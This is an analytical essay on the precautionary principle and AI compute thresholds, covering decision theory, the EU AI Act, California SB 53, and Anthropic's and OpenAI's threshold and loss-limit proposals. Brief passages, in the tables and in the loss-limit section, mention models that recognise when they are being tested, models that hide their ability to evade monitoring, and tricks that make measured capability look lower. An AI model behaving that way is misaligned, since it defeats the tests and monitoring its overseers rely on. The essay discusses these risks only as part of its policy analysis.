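The usual example of a weak version of the precautionary principle is the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes one excuse for delay but doesn't require anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, observe that someone could take no precautions and still comply, provided they gave some other reason. Applied to AI, the weak version means that governments can't refuse to set a compute threshold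 merely because nobody has proved that large models are dangerous, but it leaves open whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists endorsed a strong version of the precautionary principle. They wanted precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy in US states, mentions this version as an alternative to the usual approach of managing harms after people have adopted a technology.

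Defenders of the strong version usually have in mind a standard short of certainty, though critics sometimes take it to mean that a developer must prove a model safe beyond all doubt, which nobody could do. Suppose the evidence gives a planned model a 10% chance of having X. The developer may proceed if the regulator must show that X is more likely than not, but not if the developer must show that the chance is below 1%. For any chance between 1% and 50%, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

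The burden of proof also affects how much evidence gets produced. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company has a reason not to look for harm if it may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful, but has a reason to run tests if it must show that the product is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue that advocates of restriction must justify their estimates, based on what a government owes to people whose freedom it limits. The two sides could share the burden. The regulator would offer some evidence of a serious threat, such as a scaling extrapolation, and the developer would then have to supply test results. A law can do this with a presumption that the developer may rebut.

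### When to prepare for the worst case

Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, suggested limiting maximin to cases that meet conditions taken from the political philosopher John Rawls, and developed the idea in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). There are four conditions:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care little about what they might gain beyond the outcome that the precaution guarantees.
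3. The alternatives to the precaution could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He also argued that climate change meets the conditions, partly because stabilizing emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world production, which one might consider small compared with a catastrophe.

Consider the forecast that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may be able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Only some of the probabilities behind this forecast are reliable. Developers can predict the loss of their next model well, but estimates of the chance that a capable model leads to an attack are far less certain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts that included ratings of the probability of catastrophic harm, but such ratings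 aren't necessarily trustworthy. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median forecaster with a strong record did.

How much people care about the forgone gains depends on the duty a threshold imposes. Reporting costs a large developer little, but people would probably care more about losing $600 million in benefits to a ban.

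Few people would dispute that a mass-casualty attack is unacceptable, but they disagree about whether a threshold set too high would make one possible, since an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. Maximin also makes sense as insurance only if the precaution secures a tolerable outcome, and a low threshold may not. In the example, $950 million of the harm remains even with a report. Even a ban on every model above 10^25 FLOP would not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

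Gardiner's conditions are therefore hard to meet together here. Requiring a report sacrifices little enough to satisfy the condition about gains, but it is too weak to guarantee safety. A ban comes closer to guaranteeing safety but sacrifices too much. A low threshold could meet the conditions together only if it triggered something both light and effective, such as a report that leads officials to require strong security in the few cases that need it.

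The requirement that a threat be realistic is easiest to meet near the frontier, where several companies could not rule out by testing that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is much harder to meet at 10^21 FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, more than eight years would pass before a run of that size matched a run of 10^25 FLOP using today's methods. If they became 60 times as efficient every year, it would take a little over two years. Judgments about which threats are realistic therefore depend on estimates of algorithmic progress.

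Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly any sensible rule would favor it, so such cases offer little guidance when a precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, denying that Gardiner's principle captures what people ordinarily mean by precaution.

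### Precautions that carry risks of their own

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the best-known objection to the principle's strong version. He argues that it rules out every option, because regulation, inaction and everything in between all create some risk. A low compute threshold might delay a model that would have helped to find a treatment for a disease, while a high one might exempt a model that helps someone cause an epidemic. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice losses from a new technology more readily than the benefits they miss without it. He accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster can be sensible, as with measures against terrorism.

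One common reply is that only threats supported by some minimum level of evidence should count. Steel finds this inadequate because the evidence that a precaution would cause harm may meet the same minimum. He also rejects judging each precaution only against the danger it addresses. For example, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection can't ignore that overuse breeds resistant bacteria.

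Steel answers that a precaution must be proportional to the threat, and he divides proportionality into two requirements. The first, consistency, forbids justifying a precaution with a version of the precautionary principle that would also count against it. Each version must specify how serious the harm is, how much evidence is needed and what to do in response. Suppose a regulator adopts the version "if there is a scientifically plausible way in which an activity could lead to a catastrophe, restrict that activity", and applies it to the training of large models. A developer could use this version against a reporting duty only with a plausible account of how filing reports could cause a catastrophe. Leaked reports might help a thief, but that falls well short of a catastrophe. A ban is more doubtful, because it could leave power companies without a tool for finding security flaws, or give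 a hostile government a military lead. If these are plausible routes to catastrophe, the version also counts against the ban and cannot justify it.

The regulator could then require stronger evidence, hoping that only the original threat would meet the new standard. Steel would first choose a safety target, then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent results. This answers Sunstein's objection when the evidence for one danger is much stronger than the evidence for the other. If the evidence for both is about equally good, his objection stands, and the regulator has to compare the dangers in some other way.

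The second requirement, efficiency, is to prefer the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test. Which precaution that is depends heavily on the safety target. If officials only need to know about every very large training run, a short notification is enough and a full audit would be wasteful. Notification also imposes little burden when the target is to prevent the theft of dangerous weights, but it doesn't meet that target.

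Sunstein and other critics say that a version of the precautionary principle weak enough to be consistent is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before acting. Steel replies that the weak version still rules out some ways of making decisions. For example, it rules out requiring a full cost-benefit analysis before acting, since an agency with that rule may wait forever if nobody can supply the probabilities. Steel also examined supposed cases of excessive precaution. Often no regulation had followed, and where it had, it was usually mild and easy to reverse, like the American warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that regulators more often act too late than too early. It is weaker evidence for severe restrictions on AI, since few of the precautions he examined were severe.

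### The argument for a low threshold

Applied to training compute, the precautionary argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows at what level of compute models become dangerous, and the level could be well below the best estimate.
2. Some of the harm would be irreversible. Developers can't recall published weights, and nobody can undo deaths.
3. Scrutiny that begins too early costs little, and developers can stop once tests show that a model is harmless.
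4. Scrutiny that begins too late may miss the chance to prevent the harm.
5. Scrutiny should therefore begin below the best estimate of where danger starts.

Raman and colleagues make this argument, though mainly about limits on capability and risk. They want limits at "highly conservative levels" that regulators can revise as assessments improve, and call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They also describe two ways to apply a limit to a test result. Suppose the limit is a 10-point improvement in novices' performance, and a study finds 8 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 14. The model passes if only the average must be below the limit, but fails if the top of the interval must be below it too. Raman and colleagues say that an interval overlapping the limit should lead to a larger study. More evidence will narrow the interval, which gives the developer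 a way to clear the model.

Irreversibility strengthens the argument even for a regulator who only minimizes expected cost. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own if the decision-maker expects to learn more. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $150 million in benefits, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing would also do $1 billion of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $50 million. If the developer could spend $10 million to wait for a test that settles the question, and then publish only a safe model, the expected value would be $125 million, so waiting is better even though publishing now also has a positive expected value.

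This reasoning supports scrutiny of models of any size before publication, but it does not by itself justify a low compute threshold. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if patients die while a useful model awaits clearance.

The argument depends most on the premise that early scrutiny is cheap. If scrutiny is replaced with a ban, the conclusion no longer follows, even though the uncertainty and the irreversible harm remain. A reporting duty, however, can be justified by harms well short of a catastrophe. Given the earlier figures for a report and a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the duty is worth its cost once the possible harm exceeds $20 million. But the report has to help prevent that harm, which it can't do if no official reads it.

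Lowering the threshold also raises the total cost of scrutiny, because more models are covered. Suppose 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP, 100 exceed 10^25 and 1,000 exceed 10^24. Suppose also that each report costs $100,000, and that reporting on a dangerous model prevents $50 million of harm. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds 90 models and $9 million in costs, which is worthwhile if there is roughly a one-in-five chance that one of them is dangerous. Lowering it again to 10^24 adds 900 models and $90 million, which is worthwhile only if about two of them are dangerous. The low cost of each report therefore justifies setting the threshold somewhat below the best estimate, but not lowering it indefinitely.

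Many duties are also more burdensome than filing a report. Under European Union law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced, meaning that its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that it is still unsettled how much testing a regulator may demand under this standard. Until this is settled, the claim that early scrutiny imposes little burden is well supported for notification but much less so for extensive evaluations.

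### Catastrophes that are merely possible

Turner and Hartzell report that the philosopher Neil Manson (2002) found three parts in every formulation of the precautionary principle: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about what might cause it, and a remedy. Manson then combined the worst damage with the lowest level of knowledge to get what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible.

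Manson's objection resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment, but a god might instead punish those who believe only to be safe. Similarly, a small model might somehow cause a disaster, but restricting it might prevent a discovery that would have averted one. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to justify restricting the model, it is also enough to justify leaving it unrestricted.

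Defenders respond by requiring a credible threat. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a formulation that applies only where there is "a scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe. For a biological weapon, researchers can describe such a mechanism and check its parts. For example, a model might correct a novice's mistakes in the laboratory, and researchers can test whether novices succeed more often with the model than without it. There is no comparable mechanism to test in the idea that an unknown ability might emerge at 10^22 FLOP and do unspecified harm. Sudden improvements in some abilities are a reason to expect surprises, but not any particular catastrophe.

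Turner and Hartzell warn that if regulators need strong evidence before they recognize a threat, the precautionary principle will no longer apply to the uncertain cases it was meant for. Requiring a detailed mechanism with some support at each step seems a reasonable middle position between demanding strong evidence and demanding very little, though experts will sometimes disagree about whether a threat meets this requirement. It also limits how low a compute threshold can be, because the mechanism has to be plausible for models at the threshold.

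### A crude proxy as a first filter

Manson's objection concerns the harm, while Hooker (2024) objects to using compute as the trigger. According to Heim and Koessler, Hooker questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and suggests that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. If so, a threshold at 10^25 FLOP could fail as a precaution, burdening large harmless models while providing no protection from small dangerous ones.

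In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) calls three assumptions behind the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP problematic: that regulators can reliably measure training compute or learn it from reports, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. Governments also rely on the compute figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to verify them.

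Heim and Koessler grant that compute is a crude proxy but think Hooker's criticism lacks nuance about what a threshold is for. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and base the choice of safeguards mostly on later tests. Compute suits this purpose because it is known early and is hard to reduce without making the model weaker.

This is a good answer for harmless models. If the filter only triggers a notification, wrongly including one does little damage, and a later test can correct the mistake. But dangerous models that fall below the threshold get no later test, so the answer is a poor one for them. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these models, but better training methods will keep moving others below it. Hooker's criticism therefore does little to weaken the case for light duties above a threshold, but does much more to weaken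 the idea that models below it need no attention.

### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

Precautionary and expected-cost reasoning differ most clearly when probabilities are very small. Suppose a model might contribute to a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. As before, a report costs $100,000 and prevents 5% of the loss. A ban costs $600 million and, in this example, prevents all of it.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected saving from a report | Expected saving from a ban | Choice with the lowest expected cost |
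|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | $100 billion | Ban |
| 1 in a million | $5 million | $100 million | Report |
| 1 in a billion | $5,000 | $100,000 | Neither |

A regulator who follows maximin would choose the ban in every row. One who minimizes expected cost would require at least a report whenever the chance is above one in 50 million. Doing nothing is therefore a mistake under both rules over a huge range of probabilities, and the rules differ mainly on expensive measures.

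If the regulator had good evidence that the chance was one in a million, Gardiner's first condition would fail and his principle would not apply. The principle matters when nobody can say which row is right. The loss from a ban is small compared with $100 trillion, so if the catastrophe is realistic and the ban would prevent it, the principle favors the ban. Steel would also require the regulator to check whether banning the model creates a comparable danger.

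The philosopher Greg Bognar has argued that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary, because a regulator without probabilities can treat every outcome as equally likely and then maximize expected value. Here that would mean assigning a 50% chance to catastrophe, which favors the ban. Critics object that this method gives a false impression of knowledge, because the probabilities depend on how many outcomes the regulator lists. Adding a minor accident as a third outcome would lower the assigned chance of catastrophe to one in three, even though the regulator had learned nothing new.

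A position between the two gives the worst case extra weight without considering it alone. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) allows for such versions of the precautionary principle, which it bases on an aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities, so a person can be cautious even when the probabilities are known. If a regulator in the middle row counted the catastrophe ten times as heavily as its probability warrants, the ban would be worth $1 billion and would justify its cost. The regulator would then have to defend the factor of ten, much as a regulator who uses a cost ratio has to defend that ratio.

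Refusing every such trade-off is difficult. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any exchange between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A regulator who would never accept more catastrophic risk in return for ordinary benefits should ban the model even in the bottom row, and even if the ban cost $600 billion. Most people would reject the ban at some lower cost, and in doing so they would put a price on a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

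## How compute thresholds in law and company policy trade the two errors

Legislators have had to set compute thresholds without reliable probabilities or agreement on how much worse one error is than the other. Heim and Koessler distinguish between thresholds set above, at, and below the level of the most advanced models at the time.

A compute threshold set above the most advanced models covers no models at first. It suits a regulator who considers existing models safe enough and wants warning of the next generation, but it misses any existing model that turns out to be dangerous. A threshold set at the level of the leading models covers a handful of models, but can miss a rival that reaches the same capability with slightly less compute. A lower threshold catches more of these rivals, but also covers many models that people have used for a year or two without serious harm.

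A fixed threshold's position relative to the largest training runs changes quickly. When President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, no publicly known model had reached it. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier at that time, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach a threshold ten times its size in about 20 months and exceed it tenfold after another 20.

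Both errors can grow at the same time, because larger budgets push more harmless models over the threshold while better training methods let dangerous models stay under it. Heim and Koessler say it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move over time. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but evidence that the covered models pose little risk and a growing burden on smaller developers are reasons to raise it.

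Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models such thresholds will cover in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also consider a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But the capability a model needs to help someone build a biological weapon stays the same as companies train bigger models. Unless society's defenses improve, a moving threshold will eventually exempt new models that are as dangerous as the ones it used to cover.

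### A cheap filter before a better test

Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests, risk estimates and effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) track risk more closely than training compute does. They still prefer to filter models by training compute first and test capabilities afterward, partly because cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing how the model works. The filter would also make developers spend enough on understanding the risks.

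A lower compute threshold is worthwhile when crossing it triggers only a cheap test. In the earlier example, strong security cost a developer $20 million and prevented $500 million of harm if the model was dangerous. Suppose crossing the threshold triggers only a $500,000 test, and the developer pays for strong security only if the model fails. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones. Setting the threshold low enough to include a harmless model then costs $500,000 plus 5% of $20 million, or $1.5 million. Setting it too high to include a dangerous model loses 80% of the $480 million net benefit of security, minus the $500,000 test, or $383.5 million. The last column of the table uses the illustrative distribution for the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, with a mean of 10^26 FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

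| Crossing the threshold triggers | Extra cost of including a harmless model | Extra cost of leaving out a dangerous one | Cost ratio | Best threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security | $20 million | $480 million | 24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| A test, then security if the model fails | $1.5 million | $383.5 million | 256 | 2.2 × 10^23 |

The test lowers the best threshold by a factor of about eight. But if it caught only 5% of dangerous models, the cost ratio would fall to about 16, and the best threshold would be higher than with no test. This could happen if models can tell when they are being tested. The test also comes too late to protect the weights during training, so Heim and Koessler allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided they can be removed later.

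### Who has to prove what

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to this two-stage design. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the full set of duties applies.

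Below 10^25 FLOP, the burden is on the Commission, which can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the larger ones. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and its criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. The Act has a remedy for each error, but the remedy for wrongly including a model will probably work better than the remedy for missing a dangerous one, because a wrongly included company has reason to complain and holds the evidence it needs, while a company with a dangerous small model has little reason to draw attention to it.

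California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer can't exempt a large model by showing that it is harmless, but this does limited damage because the law's duties mostly consist of publishing documents and reporting incidents. It is more serious that the state can't extend the law to a dangerous small model.

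| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | US executive order (2023, rescinded 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and its hardware | Publish a report at release and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Notify the government of training plans, describe the protection of the weights, share the results of safety tests |
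| Can a developer rebut it? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology starting in 2027 | The Secretary of Commerce |

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Anthropic welcomed SB 53, saying it stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models become more capable or competition increases.

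The rescinded order's second threshold, a thousand times lower than its first, applied to models trained on genetic and protein sequences, and was a sensible response to unequal error costs. A model trained only on these sequences can't do most of what a large chatbot does, but it might be dangerous in its one field with much less compute. Lowering the threshold only for these models avoided covering thousands of ordinary language models.

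Congress has yet to replace the order with a law. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, counted three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One of them, the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but would not set binding federal safety standards. The White House has turned to voluntary access. According to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, an executive order directs agencies to create a framework in which developers could let the government examine certain powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. A voluntary scheme places little burden on the owner of a harmless model, but a developer that underestimates its model, or would rather not know what it can do, can stay out.

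### The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

An early sign that 10^26 FLOP might be too high a threshold came in 2025. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic added that its future models would be much bigger, so the threshold would probably still cover them.

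In December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. This showed that the threshold had missed many of them, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figures include post-training. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. He expects capability to keep rising, perhaps faster, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

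McCandlish also said, according to IT之家, that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. The structure of SB 53 makes such gaps likely. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier developer and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. But the duties to report on releases and incidents apply to frontier models, so a smaller model can be exempt from both even when its developer is covered.

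If the threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, this is clear evidence that it is under-inclusive. It also supports Hooker's warning that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete, at least for the 10^26 threshold. It does not show that the missed models were dangerous, and Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. The gap would matter more with a developer that publishes only what the law requires.

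The EU's threshold misses fewer models, since it covers every Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether "considerably less" puts some models below 10^25, because the company has not published a total for each one. 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) describes the figure as the compute for a single training run. If Anthropic built a model in several runs, the cumulative total, which both SB 53 and the EU use, could be higher.

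Estimates by outsiders are poor substitutes for these totals. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, had previously guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov's revised guess assumes half as much hardware and 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. Older chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the revised guess is about a quarter of the original. The change in number format accounts for half of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. It affects the total under SB 53, which counts operations without adjusting for how many bits each one uses.

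The rules for counting compute can also determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and another 10^25 to generate training text with an older model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but only the first figure counts if the rule covers pretraining alone. A recital in the EU's AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, includes all three. Heim and Koessler would leave out the later stages, partly because developers fine-tune models so often that they would have to keep remeasuring them. In the largest ordinary case they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning took at most about 14% as much compute as pretraining. Their argument weakens as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

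### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, recommends federal duties for a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a developer would have to:

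- publish a safety framework and certify each year that it has followed it
- publish a risk report at least every six months, and report on each significantly more capable model it releases
- engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review
- protect its weights and report critical incidents within 15 days.

The framework also lists several ways to let an agency block or deter unsafe releases, but leaves open which to use. The agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

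Under the illustrative distribution, moving a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 is like raising the cost ratio from 1 to about 5.3. Anthropic gives a different reason. McCandlish argues that capable models now take less compute, which would justify a lower threshold even if the cost ratio stayed the same. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may keep falling, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may then make sense.

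The revenue and research-spending criteria reduce over-inclusion, because a university or startup with a 10^25 FLOP model would have no duties, however many such models there are by 2028. But the criteria also create a new way to miss a dangerous model. A company that earns $400 million and spends $900 million on research would be exempt whatever it trained, and so might a small team that used an unusually efficient method.

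McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Publishing the information also helps competitors. The proposal is more credible than a request to regulate somebody else, because Anthropic expects the rule to bear heavily on itself. But the company could also benefit. A reputation for efficiency attracts investors and customers, and a company that already publishes risk reports would spend less to comply with a law requiring them than a rival that publishes none. Outsiders can't check the efficiency claim without the compute totals.

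A draft bill based on Anthropic's ideas drew criticism in October 2026 both for being too broad and for being too weak. The investor David Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That seems exaggerated if the bill keeps the June framework's financial criteria, although more companies will meet them as the industry grows. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

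Sacks is concerned with who a bill covers and Hashim with what it requires of them, so both could be right about the same bill. A bill with a low threshold and weak duties would cover many harmless models, place little burden on each, and do little about the dangerous ones it covers.

### Buffers in company policy

Companies can add a safety margin to their own policies without waiting for a law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023) required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where a test would give a warning and the point where the danger would begin.

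If a model falls just short of setting off the alarm, dangerous capabilities should require at least six times its effective compute. Anthropic would test again after a fourfold increase, which leaves a 1.5-fold margin for error. This works only if the company can convert test results into effective compute fairly accurately, because a twofold error would exceed that margin.

Post-training improvements could also use up the buffer. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training compute would have raised benchmark scores by as much as improvements such as better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold one. A model that had just passed Anthropic's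 test could therefore move past a sixfold buffer without any further pretraining. The three-monthly tests were meant to catch this, but they wouldn't help if someone had already stolen the weights or the company had published them.

Some proposals use these estimates to justify setting thresholds an order of magnitude lower, to allow for later post-training. If models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP with today's post-training, scrutiny would start at 10^25. Ten is the midpoint between 5 and 20 on a logarithmic scale, so the buffer would cover a typical gain but not the largest ones. Several improvements together might also add more than any one alone. But a forecaster who has already allowed for better post-training when estimating where danger begins would count the same improvement twice by subtracting another order of magnitude.

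Anthropic has since moved away from this design. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still stated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It explained that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections.

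Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, schedules risk reports every three to six months instead of tying them to multiples of compute. The company also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed. Dropping the compute trigger avoids needless work on a large model that is no more capable than the last one. But the deadline for an internal model starts only after somebody has recognized the danger, whereas the old rule required a test after a fourfold increase in effective compute, whatever the staff expected.

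The policy's threshold for automated research illustrates the problem. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. To judge a doubling, the company compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Such a high standard makes false alarms rare, but by the time the evidence meets it, the acceleration may be well under way. (The policy concedes that an earlier threshold with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.)

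### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed basing limits on the result of pretraining instead of on compute (central passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when a model's loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

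If better methods let a company reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a limit on loss will still catch a model that a compute threshold may miss. A commenter quoted by thezvi considers perplexity, which is calculated from loss, "directionally much better than just compute" because so much of the recent acceleration came from efficiency gains.

However, the two companies' figures are not directly comparable because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If a model with a loss of 0.90 used 30% more tokens for the same text and predicted it equally well, its loss would be 0.69. That is inside Pachocki's window, so its developer would have to stop only because of how the model splits text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this if both companies used the same text.

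Kaplan's first objection is that a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first, as GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrate. The second is that a company can make its measured loss worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. It would comply with any limit on loss and could still be extremely capable.

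An auditor would notice that trick. Subtler tricks, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, might be hard to tell from legitimate research. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Compute is harder to disguise with such tricks.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practice. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit could make the models that stay under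 it more dangerous, which is worse than failing to cover them.

Larsen and colleagues also think that post-training alone might turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. Their other main worry is an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but not yet used. Suppose a limit holds for a year while training methods become three times as efficient. A company that then abandons the limit can gain a year of progress at once, and so can anyone who has stolen the methods.

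Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. An overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and companies could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well, and want a third party to decide whether a company has complied. They see the neglect of post-training as a reason to add other limits, not to reject this one. This answers Kaplan's first objection well but the third only partly, because a later limit on post-training would not undo the shift toward reinforcement learning that had already taken place.

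Kaplan would track three other measures alongside loss. Compared with a compute threshold, each measure reduces some errors and adds others:

| Measure | Error it reduces | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Missing a strong model that took little compute | Missing a model whose developer has made its loss look worse |
| Overall capability after training | Missing a model with strong post-training, and stopping a large but weak one | Missing the danger until the model already exists |
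| Ability to evade monitoring | Missing a model that its developer can't reliably watch | Clearing a model that conceals this ability in tests |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Missing a powerful model that the company uses only internally | Blaming AI for progress that came from more staff or hardware |

Combining the four measures still requires a choice about which error to reduce. If a company has to stop when any one measure crosses its limit, it will miss fewer dangerous models but stop more harmless ones. If all four have to cross, the reverse is true. The first rule suits a light duty such as an outside review. Pachocki's limit would halt development, possibly for a long time, so a false alarm would do more harm and the case for stopping on a single measure is weaker. The same loss of 0.70 could reasonably trigger a review by itself, but a halt only if the finished model also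 proved highly capable or hard to monitor.
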